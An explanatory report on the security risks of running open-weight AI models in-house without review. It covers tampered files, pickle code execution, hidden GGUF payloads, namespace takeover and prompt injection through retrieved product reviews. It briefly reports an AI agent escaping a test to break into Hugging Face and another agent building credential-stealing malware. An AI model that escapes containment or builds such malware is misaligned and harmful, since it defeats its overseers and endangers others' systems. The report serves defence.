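# Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models Run In-House Without Security Review

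## What an organisation takes on when it runs an open model itself

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and change. Many organisations download such a model from a public site, train it a little further on their own data, and run it on servers they control, which is called in-house deployment. This keeps company data on company machines, but the organisation takes on most of the security work that an AI provider would otherwise do. The risks come from the download, from the data and software the organisation adds, and from the people who can send text to the finished system. Some organisations do no security review, which is a check of the system's files, software, data, access rights and behaviour before and during use. A fault from any of these sources can then reach a customer.

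### Models, weights and the word "open"

A language model continues text. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, and further training on conversations turns that into a chat model. Both "continue a sequence of tokens" (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). This matters for security because the operator's instructions, the customer's question and any document the software has looked up all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the basic mechanism separates instructions from quoted text.

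The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine those probabilities. The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 20.9 billion of them. Anyone can open the file and look at every weight, but they will learn very little about how the model will respond to a particular customer's question.

People often loosely call such models open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter Open Source AI Definition. It requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. (Data the developer cannot share may stay private if the developer describes it fully.) Most popular models don't meet this definition because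 their publishers keep the training data and training code secret, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. An organisation with only the weights therefore cannot search the training data for something harmful that somebody put there.

### What a download contains

A model hub is a public site, such as Hugging Face, where people upload and download models. A downloaded model is usually a folder. The largest files hold the weights, and the smaller ones include the tokenizer, a configuration file that gives the model's dimensions, and the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Some models also include their own code, which the operator's software has to run to load them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tampered weights, unsafe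 model code and manipulated tokenizers among the weaknesses at this stage, so the smaller files deserve as much suspicion as the weights.

The chat template is the least familiar of these. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* gives an example in which a customer says hello, the assistant offers help, and the customer asks for a new pair of shoes. The software stores these as three messages, each labelled with who wrote it. The template joins them into one text, marks where each message starts and ends, and adds an opening for the assistant's next reply, which the model fills in. The template is a small program stored as text that anyone can edit, and according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the standard tools upload it along with the model. Anyone who re-uploads a model can therefore also rewrite the program that assembles every prompt.

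Many downloads come from someone other than the model's original publisher. One common kind is the quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Seven billion weights need about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 3.5 at 4 bits. OpenAI did its own quantization for gpt-oss, storing most of the weights at 4.25 bits so that the smaller model could run in 16 gigabytes of memory. For many other models, volunteers and small companies make the quantized copies and upload them under their own names, often in the GGUF format. According to VIPS's reference notes for engineering students, a single GGUF file holds the configuration, the tokenizer, the chat template and the quantized weights. This is convenient, but it means that someone the organisation does not know has assembled all four parts.

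Quantizing a model can change its behaviour as well as its size. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a model looked harmless at full precision but behaved differently once quantized. If an organisation runs a quantized copy, a clean test of the original is therefore weak evidence that the copy is safe.

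The other common third-party file is the adapter. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It takes less compute to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which form the adapter. The operator loads the adapter on top of the base model, and it can alter any of the model's answers. Using a stranger's adapter is therefore as much of a security risk as running a stranger's model, even if the base model is trusted.

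### The path from the hub to the customer

The running example is a hypothetical mid-sized retailer that wants a support assistant on its website. It has a few capable software engineers but no specialist in AI security. It chooses an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card, and launches the assistant without a security review.

The engineers search the model hub for a well-known model, find the publisher's version and a long list of quantized copies, and take one that fits their hardware. They then fine-tune it on several thousand examples drawn from the retailer's years of support tickets, each with a customer's question and an employee's reply. This produces an adapter that makes the model answer in the company's manner and use its product names.

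Then they need an inference server, the software that loads the model, listens for requests over the network, applies the chat template, runs the model and sends back the reply. Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp are popular free choices. The engineers also start every conversation with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In the retailer's system prompt, they name the shop, limit the assistant to questions about orders and products, and forbid it to promise refunds.

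How reliably a model follows its system prompt depends on its training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicts between instructions by rank, with system instructions above user messages and tool output at the bottom. This ranking is a learned tendency in the weights, and no separate software enforces it. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights or adds to them, may therefore alter it.

Even a fine-tuned model lacks current information such as this week's delivery times, so the engineers add retrieval. When a question comes in, a search component finds relevant passages in the company's documents and pastes them into the prompt. The retailer lets it search the help pages, the returns policy and the product pages, which include customer reviews. Finally, the engineers add a chat window to the website that anyone can type into.

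Batzolis and colleagues also draw a loop from the finished application back to the data, because operators collect conversations and feedback and later train on them. If the retailer fine-tunes the model again every few months on new tickets and chats, what customers type in spring will have been used to train it by summer.

### What the provider did before

The retailer could have paid to send each question to a closed model run by the company that made it, which keeps the weights. Microsoft's guidance on sharing responsibility with customers divides an AI product into three layers. The platform layer is the model, the machines that run it and a safety system that screens inputs and outputs. The application layer is what someone builds on the platform, including its data sources and plug-ins. The usage layer covers users' accounts and permissions and the rules they work under. A customer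 who builds on a hosted model is already responsible for much of the application and usage layers. Microsoft says of computing generally that in your own data centre "you own the whole stack", so an organisation that runs a model there is responsible for the platform layer too.

So the retailer would have had to write a careful system prompt and keep private documents out of retrieval in either case. Running the model in-house adds the platform layer, which brings several duties that are easy to overlook because a hosted service handles them out of sight.

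Filtering is the most obvious responsibility an organisation takes on. A provider typically uses software separate from the model to screen messages for attempts to subvert it and replies for harmful content. An inference server with default settings generally passes text between the customer and the model without this screening. OpenAI warns that some enterprises using its open-weight release "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in its hosted products.

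The retailer also has to monitor for abuse itself. A provider sees traffic from many customers and can act on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which banned and reported accounts that had misused its models and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. Nobody outside the retailer sees its traffic. If a visitor spends a night probing the assistant, the only record is whatever the engineers thought to log, and somebody has to read it.

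The organisation also becomes responsible for patching. The owner of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, but OpenAI notes that it cannot add protections or withdraw access after releasing a model's weights. The retailer's copy stays as downloaded until someone at the retailer replaces it, and the inference server needs its own security updates.

Open models also come with less contractual protection. Publishers almost always license them "as is", without warranty, commitment to support or indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses), according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), guidance from the law firm Cooley, applies the same warning to harmful or inaccurate outputs as well as copyright claims. If the assistant misleads a customer, the retailer will probably have no supplier to share the cost.

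In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on this shift. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's behalf in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The two companies list 30 types of risk in five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, bias, the content a model produces, and how people and AI interact. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the companies observe that closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. They recommend controls to fill the gap, beginning with proof of where a file came from. They also say that the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and that open weights alone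 do not make a system dangerous.

Both companies have a commercial interest here. Microsoft sells hosted models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run open ones. NVIDIA also looks set to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. But people with quite different interests agree on the main point. OpenAI says much the same about a model it gives away, and Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, who defended open models in the Cybernews article, also puts the duty to secure the system on the business that deploys it.

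Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is true for someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguards, but less so for the retailer's website, where visitors can only type into a box and cannot remove a filter the retailer has placed in front of the model. The retailer can rebuild a fair part of the protection a provider supplies, but only if it knows that protection is missing, and an assistant without filters looks the same as one with them until somebody attacks it.

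The retailer cannot easily reconstruct how the model was developed. Batzolis and colleagues argue that the decisions with the largest consequences, such as the choice of training data, are made during development, and that controls at deployment can seldom undo a compromise from that stage. They based this on earlier literature and did not measure it. The claim is still plausible, since a filter catches only what its makers thought to look for.

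### Where an attacker can stand

What an attacker can do depends mostly on which part of the path they can access. Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven kinds of attacker by their access. Five positions are enough to cover the retailer's case.

| Position | What the attacker controls | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a model | Weights, tokenizer, chat template or code, before the download | A stranger uploads an altered quantized copy, and the engineers choose it |
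| Contributor of data | Some of the examples used in training | Someone files support tickets in the hope that they will end up in the fine-tuning set |
| Intruder on the server | Files, settings and logs on the operator's machines | Someone reaches the inference server and rewrites the system prompt |
| Author of a retrieved document | Text that the search component pastes into the prompt | Someone writes a product review that contains instructions for the assistant |
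| Ordinary user | Their own messages | A visitor talks the assistant into promising a refund |

"Publisher" here includes anyone who repackages a model or offers an adapter, as well as the original developer. This is the most powerful position for a remote attacker, because an altered file reaches every organisation that downloads it before they have set up any controls. It also demands patience, because the attacker seldom knows who will download the file or what they will use it for. An intruder on the server has nearly total access, but to only one victim, and must first break in. Natanzi and Tang have a class for insiders with privileged access, and an outsider who gains the same access can do much the same damage as a dishonest employee.

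An attacker who writes a document that the system retrieves relies on prompt injection, which is text in a message or document that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. The attacker does not need to use the chat window, and the victim is any customer whose question brings up the planted text.

Ordinary users look like the weakest of the five, and an attack confined to one visitor's own conversation often harms nobody else. Batzolis and colleagues still treat them as a separate class because they have legitimate access, so defences that keep strangers out don't stop them. The retailer would have to check what users type, what the assistant answers and what it has permission to do.

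One person can also occupy several positions. The same customer on the retailer's site can type into the chat window, post a review that retrieval later picks up, and file a ticket that goes into the next round of fine-tuning. Anyone with an email address can therefore reach three of the five positions without breaking into anything.

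## Why organisations run open models in-house and how often they review them

The retailer in the example gave up a provider's filters, monitoring and updates to run its own assistant. Real companies do the same for several reasons, of which cost is the most visible in 2026.

### What companies hope to gain

In November 2026 the consulting firm Capgemini released a survey of 500 executives in ten countries, all at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Nearly six in ten planned to use open-weight models more over the next year, as Marchandon reported in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*. Of those surveyed, 59% said their AI spending had run well above expectations or budget, by 24% on average. Capgemini found that a token from an open-weight model cost 87% less on average than one from a closed model. Half of the executives would still keep closed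 models for tasks complex enough to justify the price.

These are plans, they come only from large companies, and Capgemini earns fees by building AI into its clients' systems. Still, they suggest that attitudes are changing. In an earlier Capgemini poll of 1,607 executives, which Computer Weekly covered in *Execs shy away from open models and open source AI*, many preferred commercial products for their support and security.

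Capgemini also looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models through one account. In September, open-weight models accounted for 72% of the traffic but only 27% of the spending. If traffic means tokens, open-weight tokens cost about 86% less than the others, which fits the survey's figure. This is evidence that open-weight models are popular, but not that companies run them in-house, because OpenRouter's customers use machines that somebody else runs and models on private servers leave no public traffic to count.

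The best-documented in-house case is Revolut, a London-based digital bank with about 2,000 engineers. It made GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, its default coding assistant and kept Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for exceptional tasks. According to Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*, the bank began hosting GLM itself in April 2026, after some engineers had been spending between $1,000 and $10,000 a month on commercial tools. David Abitbol, who runs Revolut's AI infrastructure, said the cost of inference (running the model rather than training it) had fallen by about 90% in less than a year, to around $0.30 per million tokens. He also valued predictable costs, saying "we don't have any bill shock at the end of the month" (TechRadar, *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI*).

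All of these numbers are Revolut's own. The 90% does not necessarily include cloud services, specialist staff or monitoring, as Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* points out. A hosted service builds those costs into its price. Revolut runs GLM on 56 high-end Nvidia graphics cards, and Abitbol has not made clear whether the bank owns or rents them. At first, the model took about 14 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, and Revolut's engineers cut that to 1.7 seconds on the same hardware. A smaller company might not have the engineers to do this.

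The research institute imec tested the economics on a smaller scale in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, giving the same 64 real coding tasks to self-hosted models, rented hardware and commercial services. Owning a machine cost roughly the same per working hour as renting one, so an owner whose machine sits idle pays more. A smaller model on one graphics card solved about a third of the tasks, while the leading closed model solved 40 of the 64. The largest open-weight model matched the closed one, but it needed a machine with eight of the cards that Revolut uses. Support questions are probably easier than coding, so a small model may be good enough for the retailer, but it may not save as much as Revolut.

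Accounts of the move to open models often mention SAP, the German business software company, alongside Revolut, but the evidence for SAP is weaker. Its finance chief, Dominik Asam, told Reuters in October that SAP had taken some of the most expensive models out of its products, including its internal consulting assistant, and expected more than €2 billion in efficiency gains over two years. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* describes the replacements as open-weight, but Reuters' *SAP swaps costly AI models for cheaper alternatives* mentions only "lower-cost alternatives". These could be closed models, since SAP uses more than 70 models from suppliers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which sell cheaper closed models. The switch is good evidence of pressure on costs, but it does little to show that SAP moved to open weights, let alone that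 it runs models in-house.

Organisations also run open models in-house to keep control of their data. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 34% of respondents named data leaks through generative AI as a leading concern for the coming year, up from 22% a year before. Revolut downloads only the published weights and does not use Z.ai's online service, so its code and its engineers' questions stay inside the bank. Running a model in-house does not change who trained it, however, and Asam said that government agencies and companies in regulated industries now sometimes exclude models because of where they come from.

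Companies also want a model that nobody can take away. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Anthropic's two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and Digitalic says that customers who depended on them had to stop work. An organisation that holds the weights can keep running a model even if the developer withdraws it or changes the terms, as Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*.

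The last common reason is customisation, which is why the retailer fine-tuned its model on support tickets. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security told IT Brew, for *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, that teams can tune open-weight models for particular uses and avoid dependence on one supplier. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and developers and found that they valued open-source AI for its performance, ease of use and lower cost. They also had concerns about security, but more than three-quarters expected to use more open-source AI.

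### How many organisations check first

The most widely quoted figure on security checks comes from the same World Economic Forum report, which asked whether an organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". In the 2026 edition, 64% of respondents said yes, up from 37% a year earlier, and 36% said no. The 64% is made up of 40% who review their AI tools periodically and 24% who review them once.

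That is a large improvement, but the label "2026" is misleading. The World Economic Forum says it ran the survey from 25 August to 1 October 2025. That was about six months before Revolut started hosting GLM, so the survey cannot show whether reviews have kept up with this year's move to open-weight models.

The Forum received 873 responses and kept the 804 it judged qualified, from 92 countries. Of those, 316 came from chief information security officers, 105 from chief executives and 123 from other senior executives. The rest included academics and leaders from civil society and the public sector. The Forum does not describe the sample as random. Nearly two in five respondents were heads of security, and an organisation that employs one is more likely than most to have a review process. The figure for companies like the retailer, which has no AI security specialist, is therefore probably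 lower than 64%, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

The wording leaves more room for doubt, because the question did not distinguish between "AI tools" such as a commercial chatbot subscription, a feature in an office program and a model downloaded from a hub. A company with a thorough procedure for vetting AI vendors could truthfully answer yes even if its engineers had never applied that procedure to a free download. The question also did not establish whether companies follow their process, what the reviewers look at, whether they can stop a launch, or how many systems went live without review.

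The difference between periodic and one-time reviews matters especially for in-house models. The retailer plans to fine-tune its assistant every few months, and each round changes how the model behaves. A single check before launch would cover only the first version. If the 24% who check once treat their own models the same way, many of them will soon be running a version that nobody has reviewed.

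### How a review gets skipped

Time pressure is the best-supported cause, though the support is mostly expert opinion. The Forum's report warns that the drive to adopt new AI features "often outpaces security readiness". Wieczorek told IT Brew that the race to get access to the technology produces "people moving too fast, not fully inspecting or thinking about the models" they bring in. His firm sells security testing, so it benefits when customers worry about this. Etay Maor similarly argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (2026) that many organisations are not addressing the risks of open-weight AI. None of the three sources measured how many reviews were skipped for lack of time.

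Some organisations may also decide that a review is not worth the delay. The Forum cautions that too many controls create friction. Skipping a full review can be reasonable for an internal experiment with no sensitive data, but it becomes a mistake if the experiment changes and nobody revisits the decision.

Downloading a free model may also bypass an organisation's existing checks. In the Forum's survey, 66% of organisations evaluate the security of their suppliers and 65% involve security staff in procurement. Both checks start when somebody wants to buy something. An engineer who downloads a model from a hub signs no contract and sends no purchase order, so the security team may not hear of it. This is an inference, as the Forum did not ask about it, but it would explain how a company with careful purchasing rules ends up running a model it has not examined.

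Another plausible cause is that people think of a model as data. Most of the download is a file of numbers, which looks more like a spreadsheet than a program, and a company that requires approval for new software may have no rule for such files. But the download can also include a chat template and code that the operator's software runs, and the weights themselves resemble software in that they determine what the system does. The claim that organisations often make this mistake is an opinion, and no survey figure supports it.

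It can also be unclear who is responsible for the model. Data scientists may choose it, engineers may run the server and the customer service department may own the website, and each can assume that one of the others has checked it. A model can go unwatched even in a company with a strong engineering team. Air Street Press' *How Revolut runs AI at scale* describes a model, one of several that acted as backups for each other, which stopped working. Nobody noticed because the monitoring covered only what went in and out of the whole platform. This was a fault and not an attack, and the account does not establish that the model lacked an owner. Still, a team that can't see that a model has stopped would have trouble seeing that somebody had altered it.

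Skills are part of the same problem. In the Forum's survey, 46% of small organisations reported a lack of cybersecurity skills, compared with 29% of large ones. A small company may have few people who can review a model, and they will usually have other work.

Pilots that turn into products are familiar in software, and the same could happen with AI. The retailer's engineers might build the assistant for a two-week staff trial, using an old copy of the help pages, and reasonably decide that it needs no review. If the trial went well, a manager might ask for it on the website before the holiday season, and the engineers would connect it to live product pages and open it to the public. Each step is too small to look like the launch of a new system, so none prompts a review. This account is also opinion, as evidence about how often this happens is hard to find.

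Staff can also install a model without telling anyone, because the tools are free and a small model runs on a single graphics card. The Forum notes that suppliers often add AI to products through ordinary updates, which makes its arrival harder for organisations with few resources to understand or control. This is evidence that AI enters companies unannounced, but not direct evidence that employees are running their own models. A company's list of approved AI systems may leave out some that are in use.

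### The dispute over open and closed models

Whether open-weight models are more dangerous became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the dispute began with the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

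On 24 July a group of technology companies answered with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, SAP and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights let organisations "control their own data, evaluate and adapt models to their own needs" and avoid being tied to one provider. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that closed models are not safe by default either, because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They also said that open models allow many more people to find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

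Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed-model business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access must favour defence over attack, and thought the reverse at least equally probable. He wrote that open models potentially carry a higher risk because "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" and nobody can withdraw them after release. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

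The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested, and much of their disagreement has little to do with the retailer. Amodei is concerned that criminals or hostile governments will use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He added that a ban on use by American businesses would not address this, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The retailer is concerned that its assistant will harm its own customers. A model's release can be dangerous for the world even if the model is safe for a particular company to use. Conversely, a small model that is no help to a terrorist could still send a shopper to a fake payment page.

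Guillaume Princen, who leads Anthropic's sales outside the United States, put the case against open models more bluntly in a television interview in October. He said that "by definition, there's more risk with them", as Bergen and Mackenzie reported in *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*. He also said that he could not speak for open models and that his concern came from Anthropic's work on securing its own products. Volný's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* points out that Anthropic would gain if businesses came to see open models as riskier, but adds that a conflict of interest does not make an argument false. Many of the letter's signatories have the opposite interest, because they sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open models.

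The first argument for running a model in-house is privacy. A downloaded model on a company's own server has no need to send data back to its developer. But the data is only as private as the server, and an inference server that accepts connections from anyone on the internet removes this advantage.

Anyone can inspect an open model's weights, and an organisation can run the model as often as it likes, on any input, with no provider limiting or recording the tests. But reading the weights reveals little, and the organisation cannot verify how the developer trained the model. The Linux Foundation, which signed the letter, acknowledges in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026): "Openness alone does not guarantee trust." Somebody still has to test the model, and a large community of testers mainly benefits well-known models in their original form. Few people are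 likely to examine the particular quantized copy that the retailer chose.

Supporters of open models cite a July 2026 incident in which having the weights helped. An AI agent built on OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff used closed AI services to investigate, the services' safeguards could not tell them from attackers and blocked some of the work. According to Shivam, the staff then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. This is a good argument for a security team to keep a capable open model available, but it has less bearing on which model should answer customers' questions.

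Fixed versions are the least discussed advantage of open models, but they may be the most useful for security testing. A provider can change a hosted model at any time, and may not tell customers. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative, says that researchers discovered a change to Anthropic's Fable 5 was covertly throttling their work, and that the company had to reverse it. A downloaded model stays the same until its operator changes it. This means that flaws persist too, but a test from March is still informative in June if nobody has changed the adapter, the chat template or the server's settings.

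A retailer that runs an open model in-house does lose a provider's monitoring, but this loss matters less to the retailer than to society. Providers look across many accounts for serious misuse, such as the abuse of Claude that CBS News described. They are much less likely to notice that one shop's assistant has begun to recommend the wrong website, because they don't know which website is right. The retailer would need to watch for that with either kind of model.

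The fact that open models can't be recalled is more serious for an organisation that isn't paying attention. The retailer could replace a flawed copy the same afternoon if someone there knew which model it was running and followed the news about it. Nobody does this when a model was installed unannounced or has no owner.

Some companies take a middle option and have an outside company host an open-weight model, which divides the security exposure differently from the other two arrangements. *The Pulse*, from Gergely Orosz's newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, lists this among the ways companies have tried to cut their AI spending. Revolut uses outside hosting as well as its own servers. *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, a page by the hosting company, Nebius, describes how the bank's financial crime team turned to open models on Nebius's service when the cost of closed ones kept rising.

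| | Closed model from its provider | Open-weight model on an outside host | Open-weight model in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages | Go to the provider | Go to the host | Stay on the organisation's servers, if it secures them |
| Changes to the model | The provider decides | The host decides, but the organisation can take the weights elsewhere | The organisation decides |
| Loss of access | The provider or a government can end it | The host can end it, but others may offer the same model | Nobody outside can switch the model off |
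| Monitoring for abuse | The provider does some | Depends on the host | The organisation does it, or nobody does |
| Altered model files | The provider guards them, and customers cannot check | The host picks the copy | The organisation picks the copy and has to check it |
| A newly found flaw | The provider can fix it for everyone | The host can replace the model | The flaw stays until someone in the organisation acts |

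Neither the letter's signatories nor Amodei gave figures for how often businesses come to harm with each kind of model, so a comparison has to rest on who does the security work. Revolut has engineers who could make a slow model eight times faster, and it can assign some of them to monitor it. The retailer has a few capable people with plenty of other work. If they will check the files, monitor the conversations and install updates, an in-house model gives the retailer more privacy and stability than a closed service would. Otherwise, the closed service is safer, even though it sends every customer's question to an outside company.

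## Malicious files and lookalike models on public download sites

An organisation that runs its own model has to choose a copy and check it, and some copies on public hubs are malware. Loading a model, or following its setup instructions, can run a program that the uploader wrote, so the harm can begin before the model has answered any questions.

### How loading a model can run a stranger's code

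Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file, and PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, has long used it to save them. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order as it reads the file. Most are harmless, such as creating a list and adding numbers to it. But some import a function from a Python library and call it with arguments stored in the file, as Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO*. Complicated objects need these calls, but an attacker can use one to run an operating-system command while the file is still loading.

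In a demonstration, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, added code to a harmless PyTorch model so that it read the researcher's Google Cloud credentials. The altered model still gave the expected prediction, so somebody checking only its output would have noticed nothing.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A pickle file is therefore not in itself a sign of bad intent.

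When loading a file, recent versions of PyTorch refuse by default to call any function outside an approved list. This blocks ordinary pickle attacks, but it also blocks some legitimate models, and an engineer whose model won't load may turn the protection off. Better lists are hard to make. *PickleBall* (2025) introduced a more flexible defence, but according to Qin and colleagues, it still rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in PickleBall's own evaluation.

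Other formats have had similar problems. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in two other Python tools, Keras and Skops, that let a model file open a command shell when loaded. Nabeel and Starov (2025), who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, show in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* that attackers can also misuse legitimate functions in deep-learning libraries.

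An attacker can also put malicious code in separate files alongside the weights. Some models have a design that the standard software doesn't support, so their publishers include Python files in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs these files if the engineer switches on a setting called "trust remote code". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that this allows any Python code in the repository to run on the engineer's machine.

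On 24 November 2026, an attacker uploaded a fake fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama model to Hugging Face. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which would run before the software read any weights, and two pickle files held the same code as a backup. The code collected passwords and access keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model. The agent tested the malware on its own machine, which published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model without any weights, and Hugging Face's site showed no warning about it. Before the day was over, the company had disabled the account's 13 repositories, and JFrog found no sign of a real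 victim.

In the simplest method, the attacker adds a setup script to the repository and asks the user to run it. This requires no special file format or setting.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a file format that stores only a model's weights and the name, number type and dimensions of each block of weights. The file contains no code, so loading it should not run any. The loader also rejects a file if the blocks don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't hide extra data in it, as Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

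GGUF, the usual format for quantized copies, also stores data rather than code, but its loaders ignore anything after the last block of weights. In November 2026 Düzgün found two GGUF models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. Because the program could not start by itself, the attacker had to alter the chat template so that the model would output a request for users to run a command that unpacked it.

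Safetensors does not prevent that kind of persuasion, because a safetensors model also comes with a chat template. The same repository can contain Python code, a setup script or a pickle file. Engineers also cannot tell from the format whether somebody trained the weights to misbehave. The retailer's engineers would be right to prefer safetensors, but they would still have to check every other file in the repository.

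### How attackers get people to download a model

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. Anyone can register an account whose name resembles a well-known company's, and the security firm Protect AI describes such impostors in *Unveiling AI Supply Chain Attacks on Hugging Face*. Attackers also gave some of the malicious GGUF models the names of popular models that had not yet been released, according to the Hong Kong journalist 黃 (2026) in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

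Download counts and likes are meant to help users judge a stranger's work, but attackers can fake popularity. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages leading visitors to malware disguised as video game cheats. The pages sent visitors to GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the accounts behind the campaign had given each other about 340,000 stars. The campaign targeted gamers, but the same trick would work for a customer support model.

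Users can also download a malicious model when they use the correct name. In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks showed that when somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its old name. An attacker can then upload a malicious model at the original model's address, and software that fetches the model by name will download the attacker's version.

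If a publisher deletes its account without moving the model, downloads fail until an attacker registers the old name, and somebody may notice the failures. If the publisher first moved the model to a new account, the takeover may go unnoticed because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, and downloads keep working after the publisher deletes the old account. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model.

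Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, whose catalogue listed models from deleted accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own machine. This gave them access to the environment where Google's service ran the model. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models at addresses anyone could claim. Google now checks its catalogue daily for models from deleted accounts, but the researchers said the underlying problem remained.

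The retailer can protect itself by requesting a specific version of a model, identified by a code that Hugging Face assigns to each set of changes. If someone takes over the model's address, the request should fail because that version is no longer there. This also helps when an attacker alters a model after uploading it, as happened with the chat templates of the two GGUF models that hid a Windows program. It does not protect against malicious content already in the requested version, and both of those models contained the hidden program from the start.

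An attacker may also take over an account that is still in use. JFrog's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that 87% of the Hugging Face access tokens it found exposed in public software packages in 2025 still worked. A token that permits uploads would let a thief change a genuine publisher's models. A break-in at the hub itself would be worse. Hugging Face had one in July 2026 but said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

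### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. A company like the retailer might use it to clean its support tickets before training on them. Within weeks a copy appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS instead of openai. The most detailed report on the incident is *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) by HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems.

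The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. Their main change was to add an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script, with one version for Windows and another for Linux and macOS.

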